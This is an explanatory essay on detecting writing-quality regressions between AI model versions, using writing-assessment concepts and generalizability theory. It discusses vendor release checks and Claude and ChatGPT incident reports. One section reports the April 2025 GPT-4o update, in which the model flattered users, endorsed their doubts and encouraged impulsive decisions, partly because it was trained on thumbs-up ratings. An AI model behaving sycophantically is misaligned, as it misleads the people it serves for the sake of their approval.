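# Measuring whether a new AI model version writes worse, with methods from writing assessment

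## The question and the basic ideas of writing assessment

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The companies that run these models replace them every few months, and users often complain that the new version writes worse than the last. Software engineers use the word regression when an update breaks something that used to work. A *quality regression* is likewise a real loss of quality from one model version to the next. (The statistical technique called regression is unrelated.) Schools and examination boards have faced a similar problem for about a century. When average essay marks fall from one year to the next, the pupils may be writing worse, but the examiners may also have become stricter, or the questions harder. The field of writing assessment develops ways to tell these causes apart.

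### Two claims that models write worse

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released its GPT-5.2 model in December 2025. At a town hall for developers the next month, a questioner told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that users found the model's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025. Altman agreed, saying "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He explained that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another," and that the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering.

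This admission is some evidence, because it runs against Altman's interest and he can see internal results that outsiders cannot. But he gave no measurement, and it is unclear whether he had one. He may simply have been conceding the point to unhappy users. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), contains dozens of benchmark scores but none for prose quality. The closest is GDPval, a test in which expert judges compare the model's presentations, spreadsheets and other work products with those of professionals. Altman's comparison also leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which came out between the two models he named, so any loss could have begun before GPT-5.2.

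In autumn 2026, the startup investment firm Y Combinator made a much broader claim. Jared Friedman wrote in its *Requests for Startups* that language models have "actually gotten worse at writing" as they improved at code and mathematics, and that current ones sound more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025. He called the problem structural, saying that the reward signals that make a model good at code "actively flatten voice and style." Friedman was also advertising for founders to build a model that writes better, which gives him a reason to think there is a gap in the market. He may be right, but he named no models and cited no readers, texts or counts to support the claim or the mechanism he proposed.

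In *Is AI getting worse at writing?*, the newsletter writer Fogarty (2026) passed Friedman's claim on to her readers that November. She also reported a small piece of data from a group called Parse, which had given the same 1,500 prompts to four ChatGPT models and counted the answers containing "I'd". The share rose dramatically over the successive models. This is a change in the texts themselves, so readers' moods can't explain it, but it doesn't establish that the prose got worse.

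Claims that new models write better have rested on little evidence. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI promised "compelling, resonant writing with literary depth and rhythm" and, as Fortune (2025) reported, supplied side-by-side examples. Seven months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced "stronger writing" and supported the claim with one pair of poems about a Philadelphia mailman's last day at work. OpenAI picked the poems itself and added its own comment on why the newer one was better. For factual errors, by contrast, the same announcement reported percentages from two internal evaluations, including a 26.8% reduction in invented information on questions in fields such as medicine and law when the model could search the web.

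### How a model version is made

Friedman's mechanism depends on how companies train their models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual sequence. A company starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text from an enormous collection of it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns from answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, it writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes highly scored kinds of answer more likely. Everything after the base model is *post-training*. The reward signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. A company that changes the weights to get better code can therefore alter the prose without intending to. The product can keep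 the same name when the model changes. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training.

Post-training changes prose. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared four successive training stages of one open model, OLMo 32B, by having the model at each stage continue the same openings of human short stories. They measured how unevenly a story moves between topics, since human writers tend to dwell on a subject and then jump. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the base model's continuations were 8.0% less uneven than the human originals. The gap grew to 15.1% after supervised fine-tuning and to 22.2% after a stage that trains on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Emotional content changed even more, going from more conflict than in the human stories to less. Sentences of conflict made up 47% of the base model's continuations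 and 7.5% of the final model's, compared with about 20% of the human ones.

This supports Friedman's claim that post-training flattens prose, but it fits less well with his claim that rewards for code are to blame. The last stage of OLMo's training, which rewards answers that a program can check, is the closest thing in the study to those rewards. It left the topic measure at 22.2% and hardly changed the measures of style, so in this model the flattening on both had already happened. One open model is weak evidence about commercial systems, which may get far more training of this kind, but the result does suggest that his two claims are separate hypotheses.

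Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found a similar narrowing in two smaller model families. They used a model from the other family to measure how unpredictable each story was, word-piece by word-piece. Post-training lowered this unpredictability by 7.0 to 9.2% in one family and 24 to 25% in the other. Predictable prose may bore a reader of fiction but suit a reader of instructions. Li and colleagues asked no readers and rightly make no claim about story quality. They showed that the texts changed, but a quality regression requires a change for the worse.

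### Construct, score, rater, reliability, validity

Whether a new model version writes worse depends on the quality in question. Assessment specialists call the quality that a score is meant to capture the *construct*. Clarity of prose and vividness in fiction are different constructs. Complaints about models tend to combine several. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, quotes a reviewer who said GPT-5.2 had a "flatter tone", translated less well, and forgot or contradicted details in contracts and other long documents. The flatter tone is a fault in the prose, but a model could write excellent prose and still lose track of what it has read. If the reviewer had given the model a single mark out of ten, readers couldn't have told which of these qualities it measured.

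AI Sidequest, Fogarty's newsletter, compared letters by GPT-4o and GPT-5 asking a city council representative to repair potholes. GPT-4o's letter was longer and more emotional. The difference felt more like one of "model personality" than of writing quality, and the newsletter's verdict was "Hard to say". That seems fair, since GPT-4o's letter is warmer and GPT-5's is more concise. If the construct is success in getting the street repaired, only the council's response could show which letter is better.

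A *score* is the number or ranking that someone gives a text, such as 5 out of 7 for the clarity of the pothole letter, or a judgment that the shorter letter is better. The *rater* is whoever gives the score, such as a teacher, the council representative, or a language model instructed to grade letters.

*Reliability* is how far scores would stay the same if the measurement were repeated. If one teacher gives the pothole letter 6 out of 7 for clarity and another gives it 3, or the same teacher gives it 6 today and 3 next month, we can't learn much about the letter from either score. *Validity* is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. A program that scores letters by counting their words always gives the same letter the same score, so it is perfectly reliable, but it is nearly useless as a measure of clarity. Validity does require reliability, because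 marks that vary at random cannot be a good measure of anything.

Parse's count of "I'd" resembles the word-counting program in that anyone who repeats it on the same answers will get the same figure. Connecting that figure with robotic prose would take a further argument, and preferably evidence from readers. OpenAI's two poems have the opposite problem. Emotional effect is at least a plausible construct for a poem, but one pair is not enough to estimate how often the newer model would win.

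### Four ways for a score to fall

Suppose now that someone has chosen a construct and collected scores for an old version and a new one, and the average has gone down. The drop has four possible sources:

**observed change in scores = change in the texts + change in the raters + change in the tasks + error**

Suppose readers rate answers from 1 to 10, and the average falls from 7.0 for the old version to 6.5 for the new one.

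A drop in scores may come entirely from a change in the texts. For example, the same readers, applying the same standards to answers to the same requests, may score the new answers half a point lower because the sentences are harder to follow. Even then, the cause may lie outside the model, for instance in a fault in the system that serves it to users.

The average score can also fall when the texts are just as good but the raters have changed. If half of the raters leave and their replacements mark everything one point lower, the average falls by half a point. Scores can fall even if nobody leaves, because the original raters may have grown harder to please, perhaps because they have tired of the style.

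A change in the mix of tasks can also change the average score. Suppose both versions score 8 for emails and 6 for short stories. In the first month, users ask for equal numbers of each, and the average is 7.0. In the second month, three-quarters of requests are for stories, and the average falls to 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 6 = 6.5, even though the new version is as good as the old one at both tasks.

Ratings also contain random error, because a model gives a different answer each time it receives the same prompt, and a reader may rate the same text differently on different days. Suppose that single ratings scatter around a version's true average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that each version gets 16 independent ratings, each on a separate text. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/16), or about 0.53. If the two versions were equally good,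 the new one would still score at least half a point lower about one time in six. With 400 ratings each, the standard error shrinks to 0.11, and a drop that large would almost never occur by chance.

A change in scores combines changes in writing quality, reader strictness and task difficulty, which can have opposite effects. If a new version writes 0.3 points better, but stricter readers lower its score by 0.5 and harder tasks lower it by another 0.3, its score falls by half a point. More generous readers can also hide a real decline in writing quality.

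There is a wrinkle in treating this as simple addition. A reader who has tired of one model's mannerisms marks down the texts that have them and leaves other texts alone, so the size of the "change in the raters" depends on what the raters are reading. The sum becomes exact only when one fixes an order. Write M(version, raters, tasks) for the average that an unlimited number of ratings would give, and replace the old conditions one at a time:

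- change in the texts = M(new, old, old) − M(old, old, old)
- change in the raters = M(new, new, old) − M(new, old, old)
- change in the tasks = M(new, new, new) − M(new, new, old)

When the three lines are added, the middle quantities cancel, and any gap between the observed difference and that total is error. Taking the changes in a different order may divide the total differently. To claim that quality has regressed is to make a claim about the first line, namely that readers with the old standards would score the new version lower on the old tasks. This is hard to observe because the readers' standards may have changed by the time the new version exists.

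The public verdicts on OpenAI's models look less contradictory in this light. When GPT-5 launched, the blogger thezvi's *GPT-5s Are Alive* listed better writing as one of the model's two big gains, comparing it mainly with a model called o3. The users who complained about GPT-5.2 were comparing it with GPT-4.5. Both could be right, since the raters and the pairs of versions were different, and presumably the tasks were too. TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'screwed up' the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2* mentions the site's own tests, which rated GPT-5.2 about level with Google's Gemini 3. Such tests can't show whether OpenAI's models got better or worse, because they don't include an older one. Friedman's comparison is the most vulnerable to error because it reaches back as much as two years, long enough for readers' standards and requests to have shifted a good deal.

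### What a model can write and what it writes by default

Friedman wrote both that models have become worse at writing and that they sound more robotic. The first claim is about capability, the best prose a model can produce under suitable instructions. The second is about default behaviour, the prose it produces in response to a plain request. A new version can get worse in one of these respects without getting worse in the other.

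To see which has happened, a tester can run each version twice on the same tasks, once with the bare request and once with careful instructions about style. If the old version scores 7.0 bare and 7.6 with instructions, and the new one scores 6.5 and 7.6, there is no sign of lost capability, but the default has dropped by half a point, which most users would notice. The default also depends partly on settings. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of the model's tone, so two people complaining about the same version may have been reading different defaults.

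Instructions do not always fix a model's style. The blogger Goedecke, who disliked a style he had not found in GPT-4.5, reported that changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) could tone it down, but that it was "too baked-in to avoid entirely." Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* reports that older language models used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at two to five times the human rate, and that models trained to follow instructions differed most from human writers. It also suggests that their dense, noun-heavy style limits their ability to imitate other styles. If so, post-training can reduce the range of styles a model can write in, as well as change its default style.

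Capability is harder to measure than the default, because a test shows only the best prose that the tester's prompts brought out. A model that writes poorly with one set of style instructions might write well with a better set, whereas poor writing in response to the bare request does show how the model writes by default.

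## What AI companies check before a release and what those checks missed

A company can compare a new version with the old one before releasing it. In May 2025, after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI described the checks it ran before each release: offline evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations and small trials with users. It did not list prose quality among the things these checks measured, but some of them could detect a change in it.

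### OpenAI's four checks

An offline evaluation runs a model on a stored set of prompts and scores the answers, without involving users. OpenAI's sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. If both versions answer the same prompts, a difference in their scores can't come from a change in the tasks. But the evaluation measures only what its scoring rules cover. If a program marks explanations of a tax form only by checking the figures, a muddled explanation with the right figures gets the same mark as a clear one. Chat performance and personality are the categories most likely to reflect the quality of the prose, and OpenAI didn't explain how it scored them.

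OpenAI's own experts also spent a good deal of time talking to each new model, in sessions the company informally called "vibe checks". These testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. People who read without a checklist can notice a fault that nobody thought to test for, such as a new habit of ending every answer with a slogan. Of the four checks, this one probably has the best chance of catching a decline in prose. But a tester's impression is hard to interpret. Unless testers put the same questions to both versions, they are comparing new answers with their memory of old ones, and the model may seem worse because of the questions they happened to ask.

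The safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and the model's answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide. A bad result could stop a launch, but these tests have little to do with how well the model writes.

The last check was an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people used the model. Both groups use the model over the same period, and if OpenAI assigns people to them at random, their standards and requests should be similar on average. That makes the A/B test the best of the four checks at ruling out changes in the raters and the tasks.

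The trial's weakness is that a thumbs-up covers everything about an answer at once, and OpenAI described the results as aggregate metrics. Suppose a tenth of requests are for prose that the user will read closely, and users prefer the new version's answer in 40% of those cases and 52% of the others. Overall, they prefer the new version 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 52% = 50.8% of the time. This result would support the release, even though the new version does clearly worse on the writing requests. OpenAI would have to separate the results by kind of request to see the decline.

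### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Sycophancy is a different construct from clarity or style, though it appears in the wording and tone of the answers.

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the new signal made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

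Before the launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the good test results and launched. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

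The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because thumbs ratings had helped train the update and were also among the measures used in the trial. A model trained to give answers that people approve of should do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its answers have improved.

OpenAI concluded that it should have paid closer attention to its testers. That seems right for this launch, but it is hard to generalise from a case chosen for study because it went wrong. If at least one tester feels uneasy before every update, such unease can't distinguish bad updates from good ones. To find out, OpenAI would need to record testers' verdicts before each launch and compare them with what users later reported, but it published no such record.

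OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Its largest promise was to treat behaviour problems, including those with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do this based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing ..."

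Under that rule, a few testers who found the prose worse could in principle stop a release. But OpenAI didn't say how many testers would have to object, or how strongly, and poor prose isn't on its list unless it counts as personality. OpenAI also wrote that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, "like changes in tone or style", so users will keep finding some of these faults after release. Seven months later it released GPT-5.2, whose writing Altman later called a failure. His account doesn't show whether the revised checks found no problem or OpenAI knew of one and launched anyway.

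### Real declines with causes outside post-training

Users complained about GPT-4o, and OpenAI traced the cause to the model's training. Users of Anthropic's Claude models have twice reported a real decline that post-training did not cause.

The first reports came in August and early September 2025. They initially looked like normal variation in performance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), but Anthropic eventually found three bugs in the systems that serve the models. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses more often than it should have, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. One bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, with a larger effect from August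 29, according to Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025). The log dates another bug, which affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and two other models, to August 26 through September 5. The bug that sent requests to the wrong servers affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on August 31, according to an excerpt from InfoQ's article on the site Briefly.

A fault of this kind is hard to detect in an average score. Suppose that 16% of answers lose a full point on a ten-point scale and the rest are unharmed. The average falls by only 0.16. With 400 ratings of each version and the same scatter as in the earlier example, the standard error of the difference is 0.11, so a drop of that size could easily be chance. The 16% figure was the peak, so at other times the average would have fallen even less. But a user can see stray characters in a single answer, and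 Anthropic credited detailed reports from users with helping it to isolate the bugs.

In *Anthropic*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the company's admission that its own evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason it gave was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. An evaluation that checks only the final result will give full marks to an answer that makes a mistake halfway and then recovers, but someone reading the answer as prose still has to read the mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the texts that people were complaining about. The company runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, each of which needs its own adjustments, so the same model can go wrong in several ways.

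In spring 2026 the complaints were mainly about Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the models:

- From March 4 to April 7, Claude Code used medium instead of high "reasoning effort" by default, which means that the model did less thinking before it answered.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for over an hour. This made the model forgetful and repetitive.
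- From April 16 to April 20, the system prompt told the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and to write no more than 25 words between one action and the next.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. The deletion bug had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company.

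The change in reasoning effort was a different sort of failure. Anthropic's tests had correctly shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster, and the company judged the trade worthwhile, but users disagreed. Most of them stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find, so the default largely determined the quality they experienced.

The length limit is the case most closely related to writing. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks, and none of its evaluations showed a loss. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit immediately.

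A drop on one evaluation may be due to chance. If Anthropic ran 20 evaluations and each had a 5% chance of showing such a drop by accident, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The result for two models is much better evidence. If accidental drops in the two models are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 evaluations would show a false drop for both is about 5%. These numbers are illustrative, since Anthropic gave neither the number of evaluations nor their margins of error. Still, removing one line from a prompt is easy, and the company was right not to wait for certainty. It reported damage to coding quality but published nothing on whether the shorter answers were easier or harder to read.

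The limit also went live on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone who found the new model curt in Claude Code that week couldn't have known whether the model or the instruction that set the limit was responsible.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, introduce risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the exact public version. These measures should catch more faults of the same kind.

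Companies publish postmortems when they find a fault, but rarely when a complaint leads nowhere, so the two Anthropic cases can't be used to estimate how often users are right. They do show that a company can't conclude users are imagining a change just because its evaluations don't detect one.

### Writing quality in the newest release documents

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes an announcement and a system card, a longer document on how it tested the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) is over 200 pages long. Its chapter on capabilities has headings for software engineering, mathematics, long documents, search, professional work, health care, languages and the life sciences, but none for writing. Anthropic does compare versions closely in other areas. In a test of the model's conduct,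 for example, it reported "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior" compared with Claude Opus 5. It therefore already has a process for reporting that a new model is worse than an older one at something, and could apply that process to writing.

The nearest entries in the card are GDPval-AA v2 and AA-Briefcase, two tests of professional work in which a judge evaluates the finished product, as the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Clear writing may well help a report win, but so will correct figures and a good layout. He adds that the newer Fable 5.2 still trails Claude Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for most tasks, on both tests. He also prefers Opus 5.5 for editing, calling it "actively better there". His preference agrees with the scores, but it is one writer's view. Opus also belongs to a separate line of Claude models, so the gap isn't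 a regression in Fable.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the models "communicate more clearly" than earlier Fable and Mythos models. Clarity is a sensible construct to measure, and the earlier models are the right comparison. But the report doesn't include the number of testers, the texts they read, or how often they preferred the new models, so nobody can judge the claim or repeat the test.

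OpenAI's recent documents are similar. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, has sections on professional outputs, computer use, code style, cybersecurity and safety, but none on prose. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) summarises the benchmark results, which cover professional, scientific, legal and coding tasks. OpenAI said that Astra's documents follow users' templates and the conventions of their fields more closely, which is a claim about form. OpenAI's announcement of the earlier GPT-6 Astra included a testimonial from an executive at Cognition, which builds products on such models, who found the model's reports "clearer and more concise".

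Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that outside testers with early access repeatedly complained that the models' summaries were needlessly hard to understand. OpenAI was advertising that both models do better work with fewer output tokens (the word-pieces in which models write). Pressure to be brief could have made the summaries dense, but no one has tested that explanation. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch, and that some reviewers had missed them. He may be right, and the summaries may have improved, but changes that late leave very little time to check the prose of the released model.

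System cards have a narrower purpose than announcements. OpenAI publishes its cards on *Deployment safety*, a site about making systems safe and measuring risks, so they are unlikely to include a study of prose style. In the card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI compared each model with its GPT-5.1 counterpart mainly on whether it avoided producing forbidden content. OpenAI built those tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Such tests are useful for detecting improvement but poor at detecting decline, because they leave out the tasks that the old version did well, where a new version has the most room to get worse. A test for declines in prose quality would need many of those tasks.

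The companies may have better measurements that they have not published. In 2025, OpenAI listed chat performance and personality among its offline evaluations, but its announcements gave no scores for either.

### What the checks sample and what they compare

Assessment specialists use the word *facet* for a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the prompt, the rater or the day. A result is more trustworthy if it holds up when these conditions vary. Together, OpenAI's four checks cover several facets reasonably well, since they include both stored prompts and real requests, and both expert readers and ordinary users. But each check covers only some of these facets. The experts judge a small number of conversations, and the A/B test collects many reactions but gives little information about the reasons for them.

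Testing a model only once, before release, leaves a bigger gap, because the faults in both Anthropic cases appeared in models that were already in use. Only repeated testing of the live product, with the same prompts each time, has much chance of catching such faults. That testing would also have to cover every kind of hardware and include long or interrupted sessions, since the deletion bug had no effect in a new conversation.

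Test results also depend on the model's settings. Every, a technology publication, found in its writing tests that Fable 5.1 did better at higher levels of reasoning effort, but the Claude app uses medium effort by default. A company that tests prose at high effort may therefore publish a score for writing that most of its users never see. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gave results as a curve across effort levels instead of a single score, a format that would also suit a test of prose.

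The results of a check also depend on which old model is used for comparison. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it published a table pairing each new model with its predecessor, such as the standard GPT-5 model with GPT-4o and the version that reasons at length with o3. The table doesn't include GPT-4.5, whose prose users later compared with GPT-5.2's. A company could therefore find no decline in any official pair without having made the comparison its users were making.

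Even with the right pair, the comparison needs a fixed reference. Examiners use *anchor texts*, pieces of writing that they score again later to see whether their standard has changed. None of the checks OpenAI described includes one. Running the old model again is a partial substitute, but the old model may have changed too. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that its figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in previous cards. If an old model's clarity score rose from one card to the next, a reader couldn't tell whether the model had improved or the scoring had become more lenient. Rescoring outputs saved on the day of the model's release would settle the question, because those texts can't change.

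Without a fixed reference, small losses can also add up unnoticed. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, dated between May and September 2026. Nothing suggests that Gemini's writing declined this way, but suppose each version in such a series wrote 0.1 points worse than the last. With 400 ratings per version, each loss would be smaller than the standard error of 0.11, so testers would be likely to dismiss it as noise. After three steps the loss would total 0.3 points, nearly three standard errors, and a tester who compared the last version directly with the first would probably detect it.

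## Generalizability theory and the sources of score variation

The standard errors calculated so far assume that ratings are independent, but in writing tests they seldom are. If ten raters read answers to the same 20 prompts, they produce 200 ratings, but an unusual prompt affects ten of those ratings and an unusual rater affects 20. To account for this, researchers use generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement. They divide the variation in scores among its sources, then predict how precise a test would be with more prompts, more raters or both.

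Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published the first full treatment of generalizability theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Earlier test theory described a score as a true value plus a single random error. An examination board can use that description to show that a student's mark is uncertain, but not to decide whether to hire more examiners or set more questions.

### Objects, facets and universes

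In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992), the psychometrician Robert Brennan introduces the terms with an invented investigator who wants to measure how well people write. Her *object of measurement* is the person, because she wants scores that distinguish one person's writing from another's. Her *facets* are essay prompts and raters, and she has to decide which of each she would accept as equally good. She might accept only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters, while another investigator wants high-school teachers, and results for one group needn't hold for the other. A person's *universe score* is the average they would get over all the acceptable prompts and raters. Nobody can collect that many scores, so the investigator has to estimate how far a score from a few prompts and raters is likely to be from the universe score.

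A facet is *random* if the prompts or raters in the test represent a larger set, and *fixed* if they are the only ones the investigator cares about. For example, a teacher can treat the three letters on this year's exam as fixed if she wants to know whether the class can write those three, but not if she wants to know whether the class can write letters in general.

### Measuring the sources: the G-study

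A generalizability study, or *G-study*, estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. Brennan, in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000), works through an example from a science assessment that California ran in 1989–1990. Students spent about 15 minutes at each of five stations. At one they worked out which materials conduct electricity, and at another why fish were dying in a lake. Three raters scored every student's written answers to every task on a scale from 0 to 4.

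The analysis compares averages. If three raters give the same answer different scores, the disagreement must come from the raters or from unexplained error. If one student does well on the leaves and badly on the lake water, while another does the reverse, there is an *interaction* between student and task. An average over three raters still contains some of the unexplained error, so the analysis estimates that error separately and subtracts it. The results are the variance components:

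| Source | Component | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Student | .298 | Differences between students' universe scores |
| Task | .092 | Some tasks are harder than others |
| Rater | .003 | Some raters are stricter than others |
| Student by task | .493 | Different students do well on different tasks |
| Student by rater | .000 | Raters rank the students differently |
| Task by rater | .002 | Raters differ over which tasks are hard |
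| Residual | .148 | The three-way interaction and all other error |

The components add up to 1.036, the variance of single scores. Only 29% of it reflects stable differences between students, while 48% comes from the interaction between student and task, and raters contributed very little. Brennan found the same pattern in many other assessments of this kind, but he attributes the small rater effect to clear scoring rules and well-trained raters. In studies from 1912 and 1913, high-school teachers gave widely varying grades to essays. People who judge a new language model's prose without training or shared rules may be more like those teachers than like trained raters.

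### Planning a test: the D-study

A decision study, or *D-study*, uses the variance components to predict the precision of tests not yet run. Averaging a student's scores over several tasks divides every component that involves tasks by the number of tasks, and averaging over raters likewise divides every component that involves raters by the number of raters. Which components count as error depends on how the scores will be used.

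To rank students, one needs to worry only about *relative error*, which changes their order. A hard set of tasks lowers everyone's score and leaves the ranking alone. But if students must reach a fixed pass mark, hard tasks can make a good student fail, so task difficulty and rater severity belong to the *absolute error*. Write s for student, t for task and r for rater, with nt tasks and nr raters:

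- relative error variance: σ²(δ) = σ²(st)/nt + σ²(sr)/nr + σ²(str)/(nt × nr)
- absolute error variance: σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(t)/nt + σ²(r)/nr + σ²(tr)/(nt × nr)

Each kind of error has its own coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of variance that comes from real differences between students:

- generalizability coefficient, for ranking: Eρ² = σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(δ)]
- dependability coefficient, for fixed standards: Φ = σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(Δ)]

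With five tasks and three raters, the relative error variance in the California data is .493/5 + .000/3 + .148/15, or about .11. The generalizability coefficient is then .298/(.298 + .11), or .73. With ten tasks and one rater, the error variance falls to .06, the generalizability coefficient rises to .82, and the dependability coefficient rises from .70 to .80. The second plan is more reliable and needs only ten readings per student instead of 15. But each student has to spend twice as long on the tasks, which is why school assessments rarely include so many.

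People often support a writing test by reporting how well two raters agree, but this can be misleading. If both raters score the same single task, a student's talent for that task raises both scores, so the student-by-task component counts as agreement instead of error. In the California data, the expected correlation between the two raters is (.298 + .493)/(.298 + .493 + .148), or .84. The coefficient for generalizing from one task and one rater to other tasks and raters is .298/.939, or .32. A board that saw only the .84 might wrongly conclude that one task was enough.

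Treating a facet as fixed has a similar effect. In *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, Huebner, Skar and Huang analysed 419 texts by elementary-school pupils, which two raters had scored on eight scales, such as organization, vocabulary and spelling. For the same scores, the dependability coefficient was .89 when they treated the scales as a sample of many possible scales and .95 when they treated them as fixed. The higher figure is legitimate only for claims about those eight scales, and they warn against fixing a facet just to get a better number.

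### How many texts a writing test needs

How well a pupil writes also depends heavily on the task. Bouwer, Béguin and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of genre on the generalizability of writing scores*, had 67 Dutch pupils aged 11 and 12 each complete 12 writing tasks, three in each of four genres: persuasive letters, argumentative essays, adventure stories and personal stories. Earlier studies had usually set one task in each genre or several tasks in one genre, so they couldn't separate the effect of genre from that of topic. Raters, usually three per text, compared each text with an average text for the same task.

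Only 10% of the variance in single scores came from general differences in writing skill. Another 11% came from differences in difficulty between genres, and 4% from pupils being better at some genres than others. Much more, 19%, came from pupils being better at some tasks than others within the same genre. Raters' differing severity on particular tasks accounted for 18%, and a residual that mixes several kinds of error accounted for 36%.

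Bouwer and colleagues estimated that a test needs 12 texts to rank pupils with a coefficient of at least .70, with three texts in each of four genres and two raters for each text. They estimated that it needs 24 texts to judge pupils against a fixed standard, with four texts in each of six genres and three raters for each text. Both designs require far more writing and rating than most schools could manage.

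The number of genres matters as well as the number of texts. From the study's variance components, 12 texts in a single genre with two raters would give a coefficient of .58 for ranking pupils across all genres, compared with .71 for 12 texts spread over four genres. To measure skill in just one genre, five tasks and five raters are enough for letters, essays or adventure stories, and three of each are enough for personal stories. The study was small and its writers were children, so the exact numbers won't carry over to adults or language models, but the warning about relying on one kind of text probably applies to them too.

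Researchers disagree about whether the interaction between writer and task is error. Some think writing skill depends on the situation, as Bouwer and colleagues acknowledge. On that view, a pupil who writes good stories and poor letters has a different level of skill in each, rather than one level that the test measures badly. The same is true of language models. If a new version writes better emails and worse stories than the old one, an average over both hides that difference, which is the most useful result.

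### From the student to the model version

In a test for a quality regression, the object of measurement is the model version instead of the student, and the tasks are the prompts given to the model. Suppose both versions answer the same prompts, and the same rater scores both answers to a given prompt. Each score then reflects the version's overall quality, the prompt's difficulty, the rater's severity, the interactions among these, and chance.

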